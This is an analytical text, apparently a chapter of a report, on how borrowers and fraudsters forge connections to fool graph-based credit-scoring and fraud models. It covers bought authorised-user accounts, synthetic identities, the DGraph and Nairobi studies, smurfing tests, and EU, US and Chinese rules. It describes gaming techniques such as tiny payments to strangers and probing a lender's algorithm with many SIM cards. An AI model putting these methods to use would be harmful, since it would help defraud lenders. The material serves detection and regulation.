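Many of these gains were large enough to change a lending decision. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whom lenders usually charge more or refuse, moved up to the next category, near-prime. Buying a link helped more when the borrower had few accounts. Among subprime borrowers with no more than two, 46.8% became near-prime and another 3.6% reached prime, the category above that. The extra account did much less for people who had recently missed payments. Of the subprime borrowers with at least two missed payments in the past two years, only 7.9% moved up to near-prime.

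The authorised-user accounts that people already had raised their scores by only 0.49 points on average, and the median effect was zero. Someone added to a parent's or spouse's account gets whatever credit history it has, but a buyer can choose one of the best accounts. Data on ordinary connections can therefore make a score look harder to manipulate than it is.

The simulation shows how one very good account could affect a score, but not how many people bought one or whether they repaid their loans. Avery and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. This is consistent with bought accounts hiding risk, but more than a third of people in the Federal Reserve sample had such accounts, presumably most of them for ordinary reasons.

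### FICO's attempt to drop the accounts

In June 2007, Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, announced that its new version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts, according to a press release quoted in The Credit Scoring Site's *A bleak account*. By March 2010, however, Avery and colleagues described a revised FICO model that still counted the accounts but gave them less weight. Regulation B is the most likely reason for the change, since a lender using a score without these accounts might fail to consider a spouse's history. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the rival VantageScore left the accounts out.

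Lenders would have lost little accuracy by ignoring authorised-user accounts. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, its KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad, fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss of accuracy was larger for people with few accounts or short histories. Scores fell by an average of 5.2 points for authorised users with no more than two accounts of their own, so much of the harm from stopping the trade would have fallen on honest people who were new to credit.

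The records date from 2003 and 2004, before the companies that Avery and colleagues describe appeared. Authorised users were then usually relatives of the account holder, and the link gave some information about how they would repay. If many strangers had bought places on accounts since then, the links would have become less informative, and ignoring them would have reduced predictive accuracy even less.

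Fair Isaac's other option was to tell real relationships from bought ones. *Piggybacking to Boost FICO Scores*, an article on the consumer website Credit.com, says the company keeps its method secret. Its guess is that the score might compare surnames and addresses or look for cards with too many users. Some cards had as many as 100 authorised users at the height of the trade. A limit on the number of users would catch those cards, but not a seller who adds two strangers to each of several cards. A check on surnames or addresses would catch more sellers, but it could also penalise a student who lives away from home and has a different surname from the parent who added her.

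The length of the relationship might be a better guide. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry from a company that sells identity checks, says that a buyer typically stays on an account for one or two billing cycles, while a family member stays for years. Buying access works because the buyer's file shows the age of the account rather than the age of the link. Under the previous section's age rule, two months on a stranger's card would count for a sixth of the full value.

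The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had taken no action against the sellers by March 2010, according to Avery and colleagues. Microblink says buying a place on an account is not clearly illegal but can amount to bank fraud in some circumstances.

#### Invented borrowers

The same trade can give a credit history to someone who does not exist. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine identity number and a false name. It starts with an empty credit file, which an authorised-user account can fill with years of on-time payments. The card issuer correctly reports the link between the two people on the account, even though one of them is not a real person.

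Microblink looks for the same card account in the files of many unrelated applicants, which it treats as a sign of synthetic or stolen identities. In a graph, this would appear as one account joined to many otherwise unconnected people. The company also recommends checking a government document against the applicant's face, because buying credit history provides neither. Microblink has an interest in making the problem look serious, and its glossary entry is weak evidence of how often this happens. The Federal Reserve simulation can't be used to estimate the frequency either, because everyone in it already had at least one account of their own.

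### Emergency contacts at a Chinese lender

The *DGraph* data described earlier come from Finvolution, a Chinese online lender that requires applicants to give the name and phone number of at least one emergency contact before each new loan. The data cover 3.7 million users and 4.3 million links, each from a user to a contact that user named. About 1.2 million of the users had borrowed, and the researchers labelled 15,509 of these borrowers as fraudsters because they had left a loan unpaid long after it was due and ignored repeated reminders.

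| Average or share | Fraudsters | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Links to contacts they named | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity to those contacts | 0.242 | 0.324 |
| Profiles with nothing missing | 19.0% | 41.8% |

Fraudsters also tended to enter their contacts over a shorter period than honest borrowers did. Other users named the two groups as contacts about equally often, so the groups differ mostly in the links they create themselves.

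The researchers' suggestion that some fraudsters name false contacts is plausible, but the data have other possible explanations. The graph includes only contacts who are themselves Finvolution users, so fraudsters can average less than one link even though naming a contact is compulsory. An invented phone number would leave no link, but neither would the number of a real friend who had never used Finvolution. The lower similarity may come partly from missing data, since fraudsters left more of their profiles blank. The fraud label is also uncertain, because it would include someone who lost a job and stopped answering the phone. The lender could learn more by calling a sample of contacts from both groups and asking whether they know the borrower.

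Whatever the reason for the differences, the links helped identify fraudsters. The table shows how well several models did on borrowers they had not seen in training.

| Model | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Node2Vec, connections only | 0.629 | 0.020 |
| Neural network, users' own data only | 0.723 | 0.027 |
| PC-GNN | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| GCN | 0.751 | 0.037 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.778 | 0.043 |
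| TGAT, which also uses the dates of links | 0.792 | 0.044 |

Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.013, and even the best model scores only about three and a half times that. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the two specialised fraud detectors, did worse than a plain GCN.

The researchers also replaced all the contact links with the same number of random ones and retrained the GCN. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.666, which was lower than the 0.722 it reached with no links between users. Replacing every link is far more extreme than anything a few dishonest applicants could do, but the result suggests what might happen if most borrowers named strangers.

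Two thirds of the users in *DGraph*'s graph had never borrowed, and removing them lowered the GCN's ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.72. A borrower might be able to create such a user just by registering a second phone number, but the paper has no evidence on whether anyone did.

### Paying Kenyans to change their phone habits

Records such as Finvolution's can't show what people would do if they knew which connections counted. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this directly in Nairobi in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025; earlier version titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Many Kenyan lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, so the researchers built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 volunteers. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app instead predicted something about each person, such as their income, and paid them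 more if the prediction was high.

The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In some weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. Some participants learned only the goal, while others also saw the exact formula and could try different numbers in a calculator.

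#### What each behaviour cost to change

The researchers assumed that each further change takes more effort than the last. If changing a behaviour by $d$ actions a week costs $\frac{1}{2}cd^2$ and each action earns a reward of $b$, a person gains most by choosing

$$d = \frac{b}{c}$$

A behaviour with a high $c$ is hard to manipulate. The table gives some of the estimates, in US cents, from the main study and from the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The last column applies the formula to a reward of one cent.

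| Behaviour rewarded | Cost $c$ | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person called during working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Different person texted | 5.45 | 0.18 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Different person who calls during working hours | 6.67 | 0.15 |

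In a graph of phone users, texting the same friend again would strengthen an existing edge, and texting someone new would create one. Sending more texts was over 150 times easier than texting more people, so a lender that counts different contacts is much harder to fool than one that counts messages. Adding contacts is still cheap, since a reward of about five and a half cents per person would be enough to add one person a week.

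Links that depend on someone else's action were sometimes harder to create than links a person can make alone. Receiving calls cost more than twice as much as making them, and getting different people to call during working hours cost about four times as much as calling them. But receiving a text cost hardly more than sending one, perhaps because friends usually reply. Requiring both sides to take part may offer little protection when the other side's part is easy.

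Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, each cent of reward brought 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the results across all behaviours were strong evidence that people did more of what the app rewarded.

The researchers surveyed 171 people, including academics and staff at the centre that ran the experiment, about how hard each behaviour is to fake. The respondents' guesses were only a rough substitute for measurement, as their correlation with the measured difficulty was 0.30. Even so, in a simulation, a formula that used the guesses predicted income better than one that did not account for manipulation, though it did not predict intelligence any better.

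#### A formula that expects manipulation

Manipulation does harm because people change their behaviour by different amounts. If everyone changed by the same amount, a lender could subtract it. Suppose one person makes 20 calls a week and another makes 22, and each extra call earns a cent. If the first person finds it four times as easy to add calls, and so adds four while the second adds one, the first now makes 24 calls and the second 23. Ease of manipulation also varied in Nairobi, where the tenth of participants who found it easiest could change their behaviour at least twice as easily as the tenth who found it hardest.

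An ordinary formula gives each behaviour a weight according to how well it predicted the outcome before anyone had a reason to change it. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ by solving

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta^\top\left(x + C^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true value the formula should predict, $x$ is a person's normal behaviour and $C$ describes how hard it is for that person to change that behaviour. The term $C^{-1}\beta$ is the change in behaviour that the weights will cause, so the formula accounts for this change in advance. In the formula for income, this reduced the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

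The table shows the average error of both formulas over all the predictions, in dollars (the root mean squared error).

| Formula | Participants knew only the goal | Participants saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary formula made its error 23% larger. When participants could see the formulas, the adjusted one was 11% more accurate than the ordinary one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was too small to be sure of.

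Keeping the ordinary formula secret gave it some protection because people were bad at guessing what it rewarded. When participants knew only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they saw the formula.

A lender might prefer to retrain an ordinary formula each time borrowers adapt. In simulations with the Kenyan data, the retrained formula was almost as accurate as the adjusted one after about four rounds, but its accuracy then fell. When predicting intelligence, it eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

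The experiment's main strength is that the researchers chose the rewards at random, so they could tell that the rewards caused the changes. But participants broke no rules by changing their behaviour and could keep the money, whereas a borrower must repay a loan and may lose access to credit if the lender notices. The app's predictions were also weak, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence. The formulas added up weighted behaviours and did not use message passing, so the costs are more useful to designers of graph models than the error figures.

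### Working out a secret rule

A determined fraudster may do better than the participants in Nairobi at guessing a secret formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who worked out what an African phone lender's loan-approval algorithm rewarded by creating data with 30 SIM cards for several months. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

This resembles a black-box attack, without the inside knowledge that Heijmans and colleagues give their simulated attacker. The brief account doesn't mention a graph model or explain which behaviour he faked. He may have made his 30 phones call one another, or imitated good borrowers' habits without forging any connections. But the method would also work against a graph model if the lender let one person open enough accounts and ask for enough decisions.

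### Whether launderers know a bank's thresholds

Money launderers have a similar reason to learn what triggers an alert. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s, many launderers were splitting up transactions to stay below the limit, a practice known as smurfing, which Congress banned in 1986. Banks now also set their own secret thresholds, but employees have sometimes helped criminals launder money and could reveal the thresholds to them.

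Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, developed a test for such leaks. If launderers know a threshold, there should be too many payments just below it and too few just above it. The test sorts payments by size into narrow bands and fits a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. The curve then predicts what share of payments $\hat{n}_i$ each band near the threshold would contain if nobody were avoiding it. With $n_i$ as the actual share, the evidence for smurfing is

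$$\zeta = \sum_{i\,\text{below}} (n_i - \hat{n}_i) + \sum_{i\,\text{above}} (\hat{n}_i - n_i)$$

For example, if the curve predicts 8.0% of payments in the band just below the threshold and 6.0% in the band just above, but the actual shares are 8.6% and 5.5%, then $\zeta$ is 1.1%. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the payments and recalculated $\zeta$ for each.

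They applied the test to two types of payment at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, and found no clear sign of smurfing. One type had around 50,000 payments in 2019 and the other around 250,000. Four of the five results were negative, meaning slightly fewer payments than expected fell below the threshold or more fell above it. The fifth was 0.12%, but its lower limit of −0.01% was just too low for it to count as evidence of smurfing.

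The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been avoiding it, payment sizes should have changed once it was gone. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference. Comparing two-month periods gave the same result. They couldn't use longer periods because a Covid-19 lockdown had changed how people paid.

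The first test could still have missed small-scale smurfing. In simulations with 50,000 payments, it missed smurfing when launderers split 49 of them but detected it when they split 249. It also relies on launderers staying close to the threshold to make as few payments as possible, so it would probably miss one who kept every payment far below it. Jensen worked at Spar Nord, but the team has published its code so that other banks can run the test on their own payments.

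The test looks only at amounts, so it can't show whether launderers at Spar Nord arranged their connections to avoid suspicion. But splitting a payment also changes the graph. Splitting one €30,000 transfer into four smaller ones adds three edges to a multigraph, and if four different people send them, they form a small fan-in. Splitting payments to stay under a limit can therefore make them easier for a graph model to detect.

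A lender could adapt the test to look for forged connections. Suppose it treats applicants more favourably once they have three confirmed contacts, and a smooth curve predicts 900 applicants with two contacts and 700 with three. If the lender instead finds 760 and 840, about 140 applicants may have added a contact to qualify. It would still have to check whether those contacts were real, since honest applicants who learned of the rule might also ask another friend to confirm.

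## Legal requirements for credit scoring

A European lender that favoured applicants with three confirmed contacts would need a legal right to use those contacts. The rules on this changed on 20 November 2026, when the European Union's new consumer credit law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. EU rules on the scoring model itself, including its resistance to manipulation, will follow in December 2027.

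### Which connections a European lender may use

The European Union's new law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), takes effect through member states' national laws and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Before agreeing to a loan, the lender must assess whether the consumer can repay it, using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan.

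Article 18 of the European Union's directive adds that "Social networks shall not be considered as an external source". On its own, this sentence might still allow lenders to use social-network data that applicants provide themselves. Recital 55 is broader and rules out any information obtained from social networks, but recitals only help to interpret a law and are not binding on their own. Article 19 also forbids lenders to process social-network data that they find in credit databases.

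The exclusion therefore covers Facebook friendships. A bank's own payment records seem to fall outside it, because they are an internal source and a bank is not a social network in the ordinary sense. Neither article defines "social network", so a payment app with a friends list would be harder to classify.

Payment graphs still have to pass the directive's other tests. Suppose a teacher sends her brother money every month. The payments are among her expenses, but his missed loan payments are information about him. A lender would have to argue that his missed payments form part of her economic circumstances. That is plausible if she depends on him for rent, but much less so if they only split restaurant bills. The argument is harder still to make for people two steps away in the graph whom she has never met. A lender could also find it difficult to show that the data is necessary where the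 graph adds little, as at the European bank that the Sberbank team studied.

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) asked legislators to specify which categories of data lenders should and should not process. The final directive only partly does this. It gives examples of permitted data, such as evidence of income and debts, and excludes social networks and the sensitive categories in EU data protection law, which include health, religion and trade union membership. It doesn't mention the finances of people the applicant pays.

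The ban on sensitive data affects payment graphs because a payment to a church, a clinic or a union can reveal a person's religion, health or union membership. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive even if they reveal such a fact only indirectly. The case concerned the published name of a person's partner, which can disclose sexual orientation. A lender that builds edges from payments would probably have to remove many of the payments first.

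Other kinds of connection are easier to classify. Recital 55 lists guarantees among the things a lender should consider, and under Article 18, lenders must assess joint applicants together. Emergency contacts are not social-network data if the applicant writes them on a form, but friends' phone numbers reveal little about anyone's finances. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade, so it does not cover the shopkeeper's loan if she borrows for her business, or the supply-chain models for companies.

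#### Who bears the loss from a forged link

The directive also requires lenders to verify the information they use, where necessary against independent documents. A lender that uses connections to score applicants would therefore seem to need to check that they are real, although the drafters probably had documents such as payslips in mind.

A lender has a strong reason to check a borrower's information before it lends. Under Article 18, a lender that later finds its assessment was wrong can't cancel the loan or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, unless the borrower knowingly withheld information or falsified what she provided. A borrower who names a false contact has clearly falsified information. But if she sends one cent to each of three strangers, the payments are real, and the lender finds them in its own records. She could argue that she neither falsified any information nor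 provided any. If a court agreed, the lender would have to keep to the contract. No court has had time to rule on such a case.

### Credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its list of high-risk uses includes, at point 5(b) of Annex III, systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. "Natural persons" excludes companies, so the act's high-risk rules would not apply to a model like *DefaultGNN* when it scores a corporation. They could apply when it scores a sole proprietor or a shopkeeper who borrows in her own name.

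The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a credit agency's system as high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision. A system that only sets prices is not high-risk, but one that both assesses the borrower and sets the price is. The guidelines also exclude systems for loans that the Commission doesn't consider essential, such as travel loans, and systems that only monitor borrowers after they have received the money. These interpretations are not binding. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

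#### The exception for fraud detection

The line between credit scoring and fraud detection is hard to draw for graph models, which can compute both scores from the same payments. Under the Commission's draft, a system whose main purpose is fraud detection stays outside the high-risk category, even when its output feeds into a credit assessment. A bank could therefore use one graph network to look for fraud rings and pass its score to a second model that decides on loans. Only the second model would have to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, even though an applicant could be refused a loan because of the first model's score.

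A single network that produced both scores would probably not qualify for the exception, so a lender might split its model in two to exempt half of it from regulation. Under the Commission's test of intended purpose, a fraud model that actually predicts repayment should not qualify either. But detecting fraud is hard to distinguish from predicting repayment in data like *DGraph*'s, where the fraud label is based on unpaid loans.

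The European Commission does not count money laundering as financial fraud, so the fraud exception doesn't cover systems that detect laundering. These systems still fall outside point 5(b) unless someone intends them to assess creditworthiness. If a bank links its money-mule detector to its credit model and intends the detector to serve both purposes, the detector may become high-risk.

Insurance has no such exception. The Irish law firm William Fry notes that a system for assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. But systems used only to manage claims are outside that category. Detectors of false medical claims, like the detectors Choi and colleagues attacked, would probably count as claims management.

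#### The ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited some kinds of social scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that ordinary credit assessment and fraud detection remain lawful if they use relevant data with proportionate safeguards. This gives lenders another reason to show that a connection is relevant to repayment. A score that penalised people for their friends' behaviour outside finance would be much harder to defend than one based on a major customer's bankruptcy.

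### What Article 15 requires against forged connections

Article 15 is the part of the act closest to the problem of forged connections. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, the duties fall into three groups:

- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an appropriate level throughout its life, and its instructions must declare the level and the measures used.
- **Robustness.** It must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people.
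- **Cybersecurity.** It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err.

Both kinds of attack are possible in a credit graph. The shopkeeper's three links are an input designed to mislead the model, and if the lender trains on her records, they could also help to poison the next model. The article requires measures against such attacks only "where appropriate", but it would be hard to argue that the attacks are irrelevant to a model whose inputs applicants can create for a few cents.

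The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits less well. It suggests a hacker breaking into a system, whereas the shopkeeper is a customer whom the bank allows to pay anyone she likes. A court could reasonably decide that permission to make a payment doesn't include permission to manipulate a score. If it decided otherwise, the lender would still have to deal with her payments under the duty of robustness, though that duty mainly covers faults.

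To comply, a lender would also have to distinguish forged links from links to real new customers, which requires information that the graph's edges don't contain. Article 15 calls for "technical and organisational measures" to achieve robustness, so asking for an invoice or ignoring very small transfers could presumably count, as could changing the model.

The article doesn't specify how many forged links a model must withstand, or require a certificate of the kind described earlier. It also doesn't specify whether the declared accuracy should include accuracy under attack. A lender could publish the ROC-AUC it measured on ordinary applicants and leave out how many rejections three small payments would reverse. The general duty of resilience would still apply, but customers and other users would learn little from the instructions about how well the model resists attack.

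*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine learning research and finds shortcomings in them. It distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from other causes, such as a shift in the population. Both kinds of cause can affect a credit graph at once if some borrowers forge contacts while others ask more friends to confirm their connection.

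#### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates that law to 8 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027. No lender is therefore in breach of Article 15 yet.

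One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management for AI providers. The others were still in development, so a lender preparing for Article 15 has no harmonised standard for how well a graph model should resist forged edges.

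### Explaining a score that depends on other people

EU data protection law already gives borrowers rights that the AI Act's delay doesn't affect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In principle, such a decision is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a law permits it, or it is necessary for a contract. If it rests on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

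In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice applied this to credit agencies. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency can therefore no longer avoid the rules by arguing that the lender refused the loan.

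The SCHUFA judgment doesn't set a threshold for drawing strongly on a score. In the Korean study, the final formula combined the agency's own score with the graph score. If the graph score had a tiny weight in that formula, it would be hard to call decisive. A lender that rejected everyone above a fixed graph score would be much closer to the SCHUFA case.

The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned the explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, but explaining the extent to which different data would have led to a different result may be.

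#### A refusal caused by a brother's debts

That method can be tried on the teacher. Her own risk is 0.3, well below the lender's cut-off of 0.5. She regularly exchanges money with a flatmate, whose risk is 0.6, and with her brother, whose risk is 0.9. The model takes the mean:

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9}{3} = 0.6$$

The lender refuses her. If it removes the flatmate, her score stays at 0.6, but if it removes the brother, her score falls to 0.45 and she passes. The most informative explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan if she had not exchanged payments with her brother. She also learns from this that the lender considers him a bad risk, which he may never have told her.

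Leaving out his name wouldn't help much, because she has only two regular contacts and probably knows which of them has money problems. A client with 200 connections, about the average in the Sberbank team's graph, would learn far less from the same statement. So explanations are most likely to expose other people when the applicant has few connections.

The Court of Justice has ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights. The judgment did not concern a graph model, so applying it to a brother's risk score is an inference.

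The brother also has rights under the GDPR, which requires companies to collect data for stated purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. The consumer credit directive leaves these principles in force. The brother never applied for this loan, and the bank collected his payment records to run his account. It is unsettled whether using them to assess his sister is compatible with that purpose.

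For consumer loans, the European Union's directive gives the teacher further rights whenever the assessment involves automated processing. She can ask for a clear explanation of its logic and risks, give her own view and request a review. According to recital 56, the explanation should include the main variables, so it would have to list "the repayment records of people you exchange money with" if that was one of them. A review could correct an unfair result, for instance if she shows that she has stopped supporting her brother.

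An honest explanation can also help a forger. If the teacher learns how the mean works, she can calculate that one new contact with a risk of 0.1 would lower it to 0.475. Participants in the Kenyan experiment used the formula in much the same way. Because European law requires the explanation, a lender can't rely on secrecy as its main defence.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American law is more specific about the reasons a lender must give. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires that statement to include the principal reasons. The regulation expressly states that telling an applicant she failed to reach the required score is not enough. These rules also cover business credit, so the shopkeeper would have a right to reasons that the EU directive doesn't give her.

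The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find the reasons for a refusal. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and pick the factors on which she did worst relative to them. Suppose the people who just passed had an average risk of 0.5 on their own records and 0.45 among their neighbours. The teacher's risk on her own record is lower, at 0.3, but the average among her neighbours is much higher, at 0.75. Her neighbours are therefore the only reason for the refusal, and it would be false to tell her that the problem was her income or credit history.

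The commentary requires a lender to give the applicant the actual reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counts against them. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the view that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving the actual reason. The circular was guidance, but the duty is in the statute and the regulation.

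The table applies the American and European rules to reasons the teacher's lender might give. No regulator has published a sample reason for a graph score, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences from the text of the rules.

| Reason given | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Your score was too low | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Your credit history | False, since her own record helped her | False for the same reason |
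| Your account activity | Probably too vague | Probably too vague |
| Repayment problems among people you exchange money with | Probably sufficient | Probably needs an account of how much it mattered |
| Your brother's missed payments | More than the rule requires, and may breach his privacy | An authority or court may have to decide |

The fourth reason is the best available in both places, though it would probably anger many customers. A lender unwilling to send a letter stating it has good grounds not to use the connection.

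American law also bars a lender from treating an applicant worse because of the race, religion or national origin of people she deals with, according to the commentary on Regulation B. A graph model could disadvantage applicants because of their associates' religion even without data on religion, since members of a congregation often pay one another. Proving discrimination from that pattern could be difficult. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to remove claims based only on a practice's unequal effects. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons.

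#### Accuracy and disputes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. Consumers can dispute an entry, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. The dispute process helps someone whose file wrongly links her to a stranger, but it is less useful against forged connections, because the person who benefits from one has no reason to dispute it.

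A forged link can also be technically accurate, as when someone pays to be added as an authorised user on a stranger's credit card account. Several federal appeals courts treat a technically accurate entry as inaccurate if it is misleading enough, but they developed that rule to protect consumers harmed by such entries.

These duties apply to companies that supply reports to others. A bank that builds a graph from its own customers' payments and uses it only for its own loans is not acting as a credit bureau, so the accuracy rule for bureaus doesn't apply to the graph. If the bank buys a connection score from an outside company, that company may well count as a credit bureau. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a proposal that would have brought many more data brokers under the act, so the older, less certain definition still applies to them.

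### China's rules on credit data

China regulates the use of connections mainly through consent and licensing. Central bank rules that took effect in January 2022 define credit information by its use, so any lawfully collected data that help to judge a person's or firm's credit can count. Phone contacts, purchases and payments can all qualify once a credit-reporting company uses them for that purpose. Unlike the EU directive, the rules do not specifically exclude social networks.

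A company that collects such information about individuals needs a licence and, in general, the person's consent. It must also collect no more than necessary. A 2013 regulation bans collecting some data, including data on religion, genes, fingerprints and medical history. To collect data on income, bank deposits or property, the company must warn the person of the possible harm and obtain written consent.

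Consent is difficult to apply to a graph because every edge involves two parties. The teacher could agree to the use of her payments, but the record of her brother's debts is his, so presumably he would have to agree as well. If only people with good records agreed, the graph would lose most of the warnings it was meant to provide.

The rules are looser for companies. The 2013 regulation expressly allows credit-reporting firms to collect information about a business from its trading partners, which suits supply-chain models like those built on Ant's data. Relying on trading partners also means a friendly supplier can confirm sales that never took place.

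## Supervisory requirements for bank models and fraud detection

Credit law mostly protects the people lenders score. It does little about models that fail to detect money mules, and the EU's AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk rules. Bank supervisors cover part of this gap because they want a bank's models to work whatever their purpose, since a bad model can lose the bank money or let criminals through. Their guidance applies to almost any statistical model a bank uses, but it contains very little about people who forge data to manipulate a model's results.

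### What model risk management involves

American supervisors define model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. For fifteen years, their main guidance on managing it was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers the same tasks: listing the models, building them carefully, having someone else check them, monitoring them in use and controlling purchased models.

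The list is called an inventory. For a graph detector, the inventory should probably record which data supply the edges and which other models use the detector's score. The agencies also ask banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. If a fraud detector and a credit model both use the payment graph, one set of forged payments can cause errors in both.

Developers state the model's purpose and then collect evidence that it works, which can include tests on later data and comparisons with other methods. A team proposing a graph neural network should therefore compare it with boosted trees that have columns describing each account's neighbours. Such trees often did as well in the fraud studies described earlier.

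Validation is a critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get the model changed. The American agencies call this "effective challenge". Part of the review covers the model's design, including the choice of data and the underlying assumptions. A validator of a graph model might ask why the developers assumed that links to honest customers make an account safer, and whether the assumption would still hold if mules started creating such links.

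The other main part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what happened later. This works reasonably well for loans, because the records show when a borrower who was approved through forgery defaults, but it works badly for fraud. Suppose 1,000 mules use a bank, the detector flags 600 and the analysts confirm them all. Unless someone else reports the other 400, the bank records them as honest. If 100 of the 600 then learn to hide behind forged links, the analysts confirm only 500, but every alert is still correct and the records still show no missed mules. A bank can find such failures only by investigating some accounts the model did not flag or by simulating the attack.

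Monitoring continues after the model goes into use. The American guidance's list of things to watch for includes changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. It doesn't include deliberate manipulation, although this would often appear as a change in clients' behaviour.

Models bought from a vendor are harder to check, because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The American agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and analyse its results. For a graph model, the bank would also need to know what counts as a connection, and the vendor may regard that definition as its most valuable secret. Several banks may buy the same detector, so a criminal who learns how to fool it at one bank could try the same technique at the others.

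### The United States

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current American guidance, which covers bank models in general. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), the letter that introduced it, replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

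The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusually complex models may also find it relevant. The 2011 letter had no such threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes in comparing the two.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though in a footnote they keep open the possibility of action if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. American banks have a separate legal duty to run anti-money-laundering programmes, so a detector that is easy to fool could still get a bank into trouble under that duty.

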